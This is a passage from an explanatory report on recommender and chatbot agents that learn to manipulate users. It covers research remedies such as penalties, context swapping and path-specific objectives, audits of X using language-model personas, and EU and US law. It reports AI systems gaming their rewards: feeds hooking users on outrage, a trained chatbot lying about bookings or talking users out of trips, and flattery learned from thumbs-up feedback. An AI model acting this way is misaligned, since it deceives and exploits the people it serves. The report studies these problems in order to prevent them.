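Here u is the user's current tastes, u₀ is their original tastes, and u_random is the tastes they would have developed if shown random items. The designer sets the weights ν₁ and ν₂, which were both 1 in the experiments. If the agent moves users far from both safe shifts, the second and third terms fall.

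The table scores the items that simulated users chose by each set of tastes. The first column of scores is ordinary engagement.

| Agent | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty kept users much closer to the safe shifts, but it reduced the long-term agent's engagement by 30%, to below even the short-sighted agent's.

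These agents trained on the simulated users themselves. A company would have to train on the network's imitation of its users, and an agent that did so scored almost as well (5.48, 5.61 and 4.43). The network was less reliable at measuring harm. It estimated that the unpenalised agent's choices were worth 1.28 to users with their original tastes, when the true value was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised agent higher, so its estimates could help a company compare two recommenders but might make either one look less harmful than it is.

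Ashton and Franklin object to the definition of a safe shift. Someone may welcome a change that random items would never have caused, and the penalty in the outrage example would also stop an agent from teaching a user to love opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways than their simulated users, so learning those changes would take more data. The platform would lose engagement by using such a penalty, and no company appears to have reported using one.

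A newer way to test a feed before release is to simulate its users with language models. *PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds an artificial social network of about 1,000 such users, modelled on X and the Chinese platform Weibo. Each has a memory of earlier rounds and a profile drawn from a real person's posts, and can post, reply, follow and unfollow. The researchers trained the model to imitate recorded actions and to prefer them to made-up alternatives. A bandit algorithm then adjusts the feed towards a chosen goal, such as more contact between opposing camps.

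Mistakes in this simulated network harm nobody, whereas an ordinary live test finds problems only after they have affected real people. But a model that imitates what people post may not predict how months of using a feed would change those people. None of the team works for X or Weibo, and either platform would have to supply the data and computing power to use the method on its own feed.

Burr and colleagues suggest a cruder method that does not require a model of users' tastes. They would add negative feedback to feedback loops that would otherwise grow, for example by mixing other opinions into a one-sided news feed or by limiting use for people at risk of addiction. If each video leads to 0.9 more on average, one video starts a chain of ten on average. If a pause lowers the figure to 0.8, the average chain falls to five.

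Besides questioning whether their proposals are paternalistic and whether opposing views help, Burr and colleagues point out that a less effective agent earns less. In this example, the company would lose half its views from the people who find it hardest to stop. They think companies might accept that loss only under regulation or a different revenue model. TikTok and others do offer screen-time controls, but a limit that users must set for themselves costs a company less than one that applies to everybody.

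### Giving no credit for changing users

The simplest way to remove the incentive to manipulate is to have the agent optimize only for the next click, as many commercial recommenders already do. But the agent then can't plan in useful ways, such as waiting for a reader's seventh article or avoiding clickbait. Companies that train for return visits, such as Kuaishou and Pinterest, have decided that this planning is worth having.

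The incentive can also return while every agent stays short-sighted. Suppose a company compares two versions of the outrage feed on new, calm users. One always shows calm items and the other always shows outrage. After n items per user, the expected clicks are:

calm: 0.5n

outrage: 0.9n − 3(1 − 0.8ⁿ)

After five items, the calm version has slightly more clicks than the outrage version (2.50 against 2.48). After six, the outrage version is ahead (3.19 against 3.00), and the gap keeps growing. If the company tests over six or more items and keeps the winner, it selects for hooking users, even though each version optimizes only for the next click.

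Krueger and colleagues saw the incentive return in this way when they repeatedly copied the best of many short-sighted learners, and again when a different outer loop adjusted a short-sighted agent to raise its total reward over several rounds. The incentive disappeared when that second loop counted only one round at a time, but copying the best learners still produced it even when each comparison covered a single round. They suspect the cause is the same mistaken credit that affected their Q-learning agent. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the round before, so it looks better than it should. A company can therefore revive the incentive by judging its agents over a longer period than they were trained on, and even short comparisons are not fully safe if it keeps copying the best agents.

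Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. On a platform, each copy would be a different group of users, so a learner that changes its users leaves the benefit to whichever learner gets them next. In their two simple tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary training, though some small groups of learners still showed it up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news site.

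Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove only the agent's gain from changing the user and leave it free to plan everything else. They call part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their example is a user's political beliefs.

The designer first marks part of the environment as delicate, such as the user's preferences, and then predicts how it would develop by default. The simplest default is no change. Other options are a known trend or what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. The agent then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the preferences followed the default, regardless of how the action would actually affect them. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts the path from the agent's decision through the user's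 preferences to the reward.

In the outrage example, the agent evaluates every item as if a calm user would stay calm. With a discount factor of 0.9, always showing outrage then scores 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 clicks, and always showing calm items scores 5. The agent therefore shows calm items, as it would at any other discount factor.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that can take two routes to an ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the calculation holds the person's position fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. It still takes the short route if the person falls in by accident.

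Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage in many cases, but on a feed it lets the agent profit from users who arrive already hooked. The agent takes their compulsion as its starting point and shows them outrage, because they click it 90% of the time. The method only stops the agent from creating compulsive users for profit.

They tested the method in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate but letting the recommenders earn loyalty through good service. Interests shifted less than with ordinary training, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced the shift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and they shifted readers' interests more than they would have without it.

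None of the methods stopped interests from shifting. Readers in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing the agent's incentive to influence users makes it safe only if those users are *stable*, meaning that influence without such an incentive seldom harms them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where this fails because the content that most interests someone today may also radicalise them. An agent that shows it to get today's click causes that harm even if it gets no reward for changing the user.

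The calculation is also hard to do on a real platform. The designer has to measure preferences, know what affects them, and work out what would have happened without the agent's influence on them. Experiments alone are not enough for this last part when effects build up over several steps, so a company would have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. Ashton and Franklin object to this method, as they do to penalties, because it gives the agent no credit for changes that users welcome.

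Training a feed this way takes little computing. The larger drawback for a platform is losing the clicks that users changed by the feed would have brought in. Two of the three researchers worked at Google's DeepMind, but the published test uses simulated readers, and Google does not appear to have announced a feed trained with this method.

### Rewarding something other than engagement

The news site could reward the agent for subscriptions that readers keep instead of for sign-ups, much as the Financial Times favours lifetime value, but the agent would then learn more slowly and need many more visitors to learn from.

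Platforms can get answers sooner by surveying users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of researchers and staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms already asked users about individual items, such as whether a post was worth their time. Because a platform can ask about only a small fraction of items, it trains a model to predict everyone's answers and adds the prediction to the ranking score.

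Clicks and likes come mostly from a small, very active share of users, while a platform can survey a random sample. However, models predict survey answers poorly. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. The survey's wording also matters. "Worth your time" is too low a standard to separate good posts from excellent ones, so YouTube offered answers up to "absolutely outstanding".

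Platforms also use *quality signals*, scores that don't depend on who is looking. Paid raters may judge whether an article is informative, or a model may detect clickbait. Another signal is whether a post gets good responses from people who usually disagree with each other.

The table shows results from live platforms. Cunningham and colleagues collected the older results, and the Facebook ones come mainly from leaked internal documents. The Pinterest results are from Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests.

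| Platform | Change to the ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, by 2017 | Lowered "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks, higher than the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook, from 2019 | Removed many quality signals for a random group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month, less activity after two years |
| Facebook, 2020 | Added predicted "worth your time" answers for political posts | 12% fewer views of misinformation in a 15-day test |
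| Facebook, 2022 | Added predicted dislikes | 3.3% higher on "worth your time", 8 to 10% less inflammatory viral content |
| Pinterest, 2026 | Lowered images that users open and abandon | 0.40% fewer unsuccessful sessions, fewer hidden and reported images |
| Pinterest, 2026 | Gave more weight to images outside a user's known interests | 0.42% more saves, 0.18% more weekly users with at least two kinds of interest |
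| Pinterest, 2026 | Added later saves and similar actions to search | 0.25% more searches that led to a significant action |

The first two rows help explain why companies have adopted quality signals. The platform loses a little engagement in the first weeks but regains it later, so a company that relied on a two-week test would have rejected the signals. For surveys, several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their prediction models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

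Pinterest's tests are the most recent, but they still measure success by saves, sessions and return visits. A user who saves more images than before counts as an improvement even if she wishes she spent less time on Pinterest. The tests show that a company can reward deeper use without hurting its business, but they don't show whether its users are glad of it.

Well-being would be a better target, but changing how a feed is ranked barely affects it in tests of a practical length. Over one to six months, such changes usually move measures of well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 6,300 answers per group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect an effect of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to rewarding "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general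 well-being after six months. Narrower questions, such as whether a teenager has had unwanted contact from strangers, work better.

An agent can also raise a survey score by changing the person who answers. Krueger and colleagues warn that any training on human feedback creates this incentive, because people whose preferences have changed may be easier to satisfy. ChatGPT users gave their opinion directly through a thumbs-up button, and rewarding thumbs-ups still helped to produce flattery. A company could keep some survey questions out of training and use them only to check the agent, but it would then have fewer answers to train on.

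*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that every reward is imperfect. The agent treats its reward as evidence about the true goal, and stays uncertain about that goal in situations its designers may not have foreseen.

Suppose the news site has only ever shown plain offers, and nine subscribers in ten stay. Rewarding sign-ups and rewarding kept contracts would then lead to the same choices. Once the staff add a countdown timer, the two rewards may lead to different choices, since nobody knows how many of the people it hurries will stay. An ordinary agent uses the timer to get more sign-ups. An agent designed to be cautious when it is unclear which reward its owner intended keeps to the plain offer, which does reasonably well on both. The site loses some sign-ups in the meantime, and the agent will never learn whether the timer is harmless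 unless it tests the timer on a few visitors or asks the staff.

Burr and colleagues doubt that making an agent uncertain about its goal is enough. An agent that infers the goal from a user's behaviour must still decide whether the user's impulses or considered choices reveal it. The method also assumes that the agent serves one person. A ride-hailing app serves both a driver who wants a high fare and a passenger who wants a low one, so it has to favour one of them. The method has influenced AI safety research, but no major recommender appears to use it.

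### Checking from outside

User controls let people correct an agent themselves. Nearly every platform has some, but few people use them. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at most a few per cent of their users adjust any ranking control other than following accounts. On Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

The default setting matters much more. According to a 2021 internal Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left it hidden when Meta hid it by default. According to other Meta documents in the case, young users rarely change their settings and described changing notifications as "overwhelming". A setting for quiet hours would therefore protect the woman with the video app mainly if it were on by default. The company chooses the default,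 and it would lose visits if quiet hours were on.

Controls also help other users, because a platform can learn from the few who press "hide" or "see less". But some people report posts to suppress their opponents, so platforms cap these signals or give less weight to users who abuse them.

To test whether an agent has an incentive to manipulate users, an outsider would need to know its reward, how far ahead it looks, and which version each user got. Companies treat these details as trade secrets. They occasionally run experiments with academics, as Meta did in 2020, but they choose when and on what terms. Outside the audits that European law requires, most researchers can only use a platform as ordinary users do and record what it shows them.

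One way to do this is to recruit volunteers. Their behaviour is real, but they are expensive, and a researcher cannot change a volunteer's age while keeping everything else the same. Another is to create test accounts, known as *sock puppets*, and have a program run them by fixed rules. These are cheaper and easier to control, but they behave less like people.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a language model to control each account instead. They wrote 14 personas, combining census data with a survey-based typology of American political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. From 5 to 28 November 2024, around the US presidential election, each account browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes. Half the sessions used X's algorithmic feed and half used its chronological feed. GPT-4o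 read each post as the persona would and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

Each persona had 80 accounts, all with the same instructions. Twenty kept the persona's own details, and three other groups of twenty each had one detail changed: the age given by the birth date, the gender suggested by the name, or the location of the internet address. If X showed one of these groups different posts, the changed detail was the likely cause, because every account followed the same policy.

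The 1,120 accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. It did not significantly increase left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning personas. Changing a persona's age, gender or location made little difference on average. For individual personas, the effects went in both directions. About twice as many were significant as chance would produce, so perhaps half of the significant effects are due to chance.

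The comparison covers every difference between the two feeds, including the algorithmic feed's use of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It also describes X as it was in late 2024. A more basic limit for studying manipulation is that Morosini and colleagues fixed each persona to isolate the platform's behaviour, so no account could become angrier, more partisan or hooked. The audit can show what X presents to different people, but not whether X changes them or gains by doing so.

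Researchers pay for such an audit and don't need the platform's consent. The platform may suspend any audit accounts it detects, so the team added human-like delays and staggered the sign-ups. They also consulted a law clinic about collecting the data.

The same design would suit the news site. An auditor could visit it with pairs of accounts that behave identically, except that one looks like a first-time visitor and the other doesn't, and count how often each type is shown the countdown clock. This would expose the targeting within days, but only the site's own records could show how many of the newcomers shown the clock later cancelled.

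## What European Union law forbids and proposes

If an audit showed that the news site displays its countdown clock mainly to newcomers, several European Union laws could apply. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices are in force. The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject them.

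A learning agent can find a harmful tactic that nobody at the company chose. The company's liability then depends mostly on whether a rule concerns the company's intent or the likely effects of its software on people.

### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company that breaks them up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

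Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception. An authority has to establish five things:

1. A company has sold an AI system, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
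4. People therefore take decisions they would not otherwise have taken.
5. Those decisions cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The system does not have to use a manipulative technique. An agent that learned to offer expensive loans to people who had just missed a rent payment could breach the article even if every offer were truthful.

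The Act doesn't define manipulation, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health-law institute at Harvard, points out. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", it also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, so it may cover tactics that an agent found by itself. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, a company need not have intended the harm. The recitals exempt distortions caused by outside factors that the company couldn't control or reasonably foresee, but a reward that the company chose is not an outside factor.

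The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind courts, cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or because human feedback rewards them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned such techniques because feedback rewarded them.

Proving significant harm is probably harder than showing that the ban covers learned tactics. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and small harms can add up. The woman whose video app notifies her at 11.40 pm might lose half an hour of sleep. One such night would hardly qualify as significant harm, so an authority would need evidence that she lost sleep for months and that the app contributed. The recitals also exempt common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws, so many cases will depend on consumer law.

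### Consumer law since 2005

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to nearly every business that sells to consumers. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care reasonably expected of a trader) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also prohibits misleading and aggressive practices and lists certain practices that are always unfair.

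The general test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires neither intent nor significant harm, so it suits tactics that an agent learns better than the AI Act does. A company that lets software experiment on its customers and never checks which tactics the software has learned may well fall short of the professional diligence the test requires. This requirement resembles the negligence standard that some philosophers propose for manipulation.

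The average consumer in the test is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, which makes it harder to object to tactics that work only on tired or hurried people. But the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. Authorities can also judge a practice aimed at a particular group by that group's average member.

The directive covers decisions to buy. The Commission and the courts have gradually interpreted it to also cover decisions to keep using a service, so it can apply to a free feed.

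Even so, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design but hasn't stopped it from spreading. She blames the complex assessments that regulators must make to prove a practice unfair.

Data-protection law also limits these agents, since an agent can adapt to a person only by processing data about them. Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms* that addictive design may breach the law's fairness and transparency requirements and call into question whether users validly consented.

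### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It covers online platforms, meaning services that publish content from their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties.

Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Like the general test for unfair practices, it doesn't require intent. But it excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data-protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), so it applies to few of the tricks platforms use to sell things.

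Two other articles concern recommender systems. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions which factors matter most in choosing what users see, and why those factors matter. A platform might comply by listing "videos you have watched" without revealing that it trains its agent to bring users back the next day.

Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer a version of each feed that doesn't use profiling. This version doesn't have to be chronological. A bandit without context uses no information about the individual user, but it could still learn that outrage gets the most clicks overall. Users also have to choose this version, and few people change such settings.

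The Act's most important rules for learning agents are probably Articles 34 and 35. Every year, the largest platforms must assess the serious risks from their services, including their algorithms, and take measures to reduce them. These risks include harm to minors, public health, and physical and mental well-being. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* notes that Article 34 doesn't mention addictive design, but a recital mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

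These articles apply whether or not anyone chose the harmful tactic. A platform can't defend itself by saying it didn't know what its agent had learned, because finding out is part of its duty. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

### The findings against TikTok

On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had breached these duties through its addictive design. Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that the finding concerns the platform's design, not illegal content. The features at issue are infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. In the Commission's view, TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the risks these features create.

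The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. An agent trained to increase engagement would be rewarded for raising both figures.

TikTok rejected the finding and pointed to its screen-time controls, but the Commission considered those too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok turn off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. Adapting the recommender system could affect what the agent is trained to do, while the other changes would limit how it can keep people watching.

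The Commission's February finding was mainly about how long people stay on TikTok. In early November 2026, the Commission also criticised the recommender for a "rabbit hole" effect, according to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). A rabbit hole forms when a feed responds to a user's interest in a harmful subject by showing more and more of it. This is the kind of positive feedback loop that could make a temporary interest last.

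Neither preliminary finding establishes a breach. TikTok can inspect the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is also examining Snapchat's design.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The duties that the Commission is enforcing against TikTok bind only the largest platforms. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would cover any business that sells to consumers in the EU, wherever it is based. It would replace the 2005 directive, keeping its rules and adding new ones for digital services. EU countries apply the directive through 27 national laws, but the Act would apply directly, starting 12 months after it enters into force.

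#### A general ban and a blacklist

Article 10 would ban traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes largely from the Digital Services Act, but the ban would extend beyond platforms and drop that Act's exclusion for practices that consumer law covers.

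The word "likely" means an authority wouldn't have to prove intent. The word "operate" suggests that a trader would be responsible for what its agent shows people, even if no employee chose it. But a court would have to decide whether selecting a different offer for each visitor counts as operating an interface. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* recommends that the law's definition of dark patterns explicitly include algorithmic systems as well as interfaces.

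The proposal also lists 62 practices that are always unfair. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, ten are dark patterns, including false impressions of scarcity and screens that present refusing an offer as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

Staff can easily apply a blacklist to an agent that chooses from a menu by deleting the forbidden options before training, but it is harder to apply one to a chatbot that writes its own messages. An agent that can't use a listed tactic may learn an unlisted one that works almost as well. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about failed bookings, their chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip. The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without a new law, but an agent can switch to unlisted tactics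 overnight.

#### A switch for addictive features

Article 17 would require services to let users turn off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row, and certain interactions with AI. According to Stanciuc, the duty applies if a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee that it would.

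Because of the reference to foresight, a developer whose companion chatbot learned in training to delay people's goodbyes could not simply answer that nobody had designed it to. Developers can foresee this kind of result more easily than they could a few years ago, because of research on replies that delay goodbyes and OpenAI's experience with flattery.

However, turning autoplay off would not change the agent's reward, so the agent would still learn to suggest the videos that keep the user watching.

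#### Adverts and prices based on profiles

Article 12 would prohibit adverts based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data such as health or political opinions. Other personalised adverts would remain legal. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that Article 12 doesn't include it. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

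Article 13's knowledge requirement is a weakness when an agent learns by itself. Suppose a pricing agent learns that people who visit late at night on old phones accept higher prices. Many of them may be short of money, but the agent has no explicit record of this and nobody at the company has checked whether they are. The company would lack the required knowledge, and the proposal wouldn't oblige it to collect more data to find out. The general ban might still apply, because it depends on likely effects.

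#### Agents that buy for the consumer

Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš reports that they cover any system that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. According to the law firm Bristows, this could include simple shopping tools with fixed rules.

A company offering such an agent would have to give consumers clear controls over which contracts need their approval. At first use, they would choose all contracts, only certain kinds (for example, those above a price limit), or none, and they could change this later. When asking for approval, the agent would have to show the price, the seller and other basic information.

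These rules address shopping agents that appear to work for the customer while favouring a seller. They wouldn't cover the news site's agent, which works for the seller. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls these shopping agents "double agents" and considers the articles on them the most innovative part of the proposal. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot tried to persuade them. Letting customers approve each purchase offers limited protection if the agent has already chosen what to recommend.

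#### Enforcement

Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority wouldn't also have to apply the general test. National authorities currently enforce consumer law, but the Commission would be able to investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but this figure depends partly on the value assigned to time lost to unwanted scrolling.

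### Feeds and chatbots for children

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. It would introduce age restrictions and require platforms, AI chatbots and other online services to build in safety from the start, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). Ströbele Romero reports that it would ban addictive features for children, whereas the Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch those features off.

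A ban would remove the problem of defaults, since children wouldn't have to find a setting. It should be easier to enforce against a fixed feature, such as infinite scroll, than against a tactic that a chatbot learns. An inspector can see whether a feed ends, but would need many conversations to tell whether a chatbot discourages children from leaving.

The company must also know which users are children. European Digital Rights objects that special rules for minors would lead to age checks on more services. It would prefer to ban outright the practices that harm both adults and children, and add protections for children only where they need them.

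### Applying the rules to the countdown clock

Whether the news site's clock is legal depends first on whether the deadline is real. The 2005 directive already bans rushing people into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer will end soon. A clock that restarts for every visitor therefore seems illegal, regardless of how the agent learned to use it. The Digital Fairness Act would keep that ban.

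An honest clock that only newcomers see is a harder case.

| Law | Status | Clock that restarts | Honest clock for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Deceptive, but the harm is probably too small | Probably legal |
| 2005 directive | In force | Banned | Depends on the effect on the average newcomer |
| Digital Services Act | In force | Doesn't apply to a site's own articles and offers | Doesn't apply |
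| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Banned | Depends on whether it is likely to manipulate |

Under the AI Act, a regulator would first have to show that the agent is an AI system. Separate Commission guidelines include reinforcement learning among the covered techniques but exclude software that relies on a very basic statistical rule. An agent with four pairs of counters might or might not qualify as an AI system.

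The agent's own records would help a regulator with the next steps. Because the agent shows offers partly at random to explore, its records amount to an experiment on visitors. Of every 1,000 newcomers who see the clock, 90 sign up, compared with 40 of every 1,000 who see the plain offer. At least 50 of the 90 would therefore not have signed up without the clock. Few companies with hand-designed pages would have such direct evidence of how a design changes people's decisions.

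About 60 of the 90 cancel within six months. If each has paid £30 before cancelling, the total loss is about £1,800, but no individual has lost much. An authority would struggle to call this significant harm.

Neither consumer law requires that much harm. The company would argue that a real deadline is useful information, and that 910 of the 1,000 newcomers saw the clock and didn't sign up. The second point wouldn't settle the case, because the average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average. The regulator's strongest evidence seems to be that the site hid the clock from returning visitors, even though the deadline was just as relevant to them.

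A less prominent part of the Digital Fairness Act might affect the agent more. Stanciuc reports that it would require renewal reminders, stop free trials from turning into paid plans unless the customer actively agrees, and let people cancel online in a few clicks. If these rules cut the site's earnings per cancelled contract from £30 to £10, the plain offer would earn more per newcomer than the clock. An agent rewarded for revenue would then switch to the plain offer, even if no court decided whether the clock was manipulative.

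### The dispute over "addictive design"

The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first proposals to use the term "addictive design" in binding provisions of EU law, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Critics disagree about whether the evidence justifies the term, who should have to act on it, and which practices the law should cover.

#### The evidence

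The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that the clinical evidence doesn't support calling these designs addictive. In its 2026 review, the Commission's own Joint Research Centre likewise treats problematic use only as a possible result of such designs.

The objection applies more to the word than to the rules. Article 17 refers to compulsive or excessive use, which can be unwelcome without being a clinical disorder, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks before anyone has proved harm. Weak evidence is a good reason not to impose a burdensome ban, but a weaker reason to deny people a switch, which inconveniences users little if the feature turns out to be harmless. Companies would lose some engagement, but mainly from people who had decided they wanted less.

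#### Who has to act

European Digital Rights criticises the proposal for leaving too much work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted features to stay off until a user turned them on. This group already favoured regulation, so the figure doesn't show what the public as a whole wants.

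Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replied that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks, which count consecutive days and encourage people to exercise or learn a language. She said the switch must be "very visible". Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that people will dismiss it without reading it, as they do with cookie banners.

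Meta's figures on hidden likes support the critics, because far more people left the number hidden when that was the default than chose to hide it when it was visible. Turning everything off by default would inconvenience a language learner who wanted a streak, but the learner would know it was missing and could turn it on. If these features are on by default, people who use an app compulsively may never look for the switch to turn them off.

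Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies could treat the switch as a defence. Some features that Article 17 would allow with a switch might breach Article 10's ban on manipulative interfaces, so she wants the law to make clear that offering a switch doesn't make manipulation legal.

#### Which people and practices

Legal scholars have broadly welcomed the proposal but question its scope. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the act's title misleading because the law would also govern offline sales. They support letting the Commission update the rules, but want that power to cover the whole blacklist and not only digital practices. They also welcome a provision confirming that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. Without it, a company could argue that consumer law doesn't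 apply to the time users spend scrolling.

The definition of vulnerability is more controversial. The proposal would include disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues see this as progress because it recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that online vulnerability often comes from temporary conditions, such as exhaustion, loneliness or money worries, and that companies can detect them. The woman who gets a notification at 11.40 pm is tired. A court might not consider ordinary tiredness serious enough, but an agent that has learned when she gives in can still exploit it.

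Apple, Google and TikTok objected to new rules, telling the Commission that existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Existing law does prohibit the restarting clock. But it may not cover the honest clock, because the Digital Services Act excludes the news site and it is unclear whether the older directive forbids such a clock.

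Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If they are right, rules about particular features will leave the cause in place. The Digital Services Act gives regulators the most direct way to change what an agent is rewarded for, because the largest platforms may have to adapt their algorithms to reduce a risk. The final decisions on TikTok could show whether the Commission will require such changes or accept only screen-time breaks and switches for turning features off.

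## What the United States, Britain and China have done

In August 2026, a judge in New Mexico found that Facebook and Instagram harm teenagers because Meta, which owns both, built them to maximise engagement. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to limit teenagers' hours, but he did not restrict what Meta trains its algorithms to do. Most American measures likewise deal with screens, subscriptions, hours and ages, not with what algorithms are trained to do. China's rules, at least on paper, forbid algorithms that make people addicted, and Britain relies mainly on general consumer law.

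### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
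- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

Neither requires intent, and nor does the EU's general test. A countdown clock that restarts for every visitor to the news site would be deceptive, but the honest clock that only newcomers see is harder to challenge. The FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial, so a loss of £30 for each subscriber who regrets signing up might qualify. But the deadline is real, and a newcomer can avoid the loss by not subscribing.

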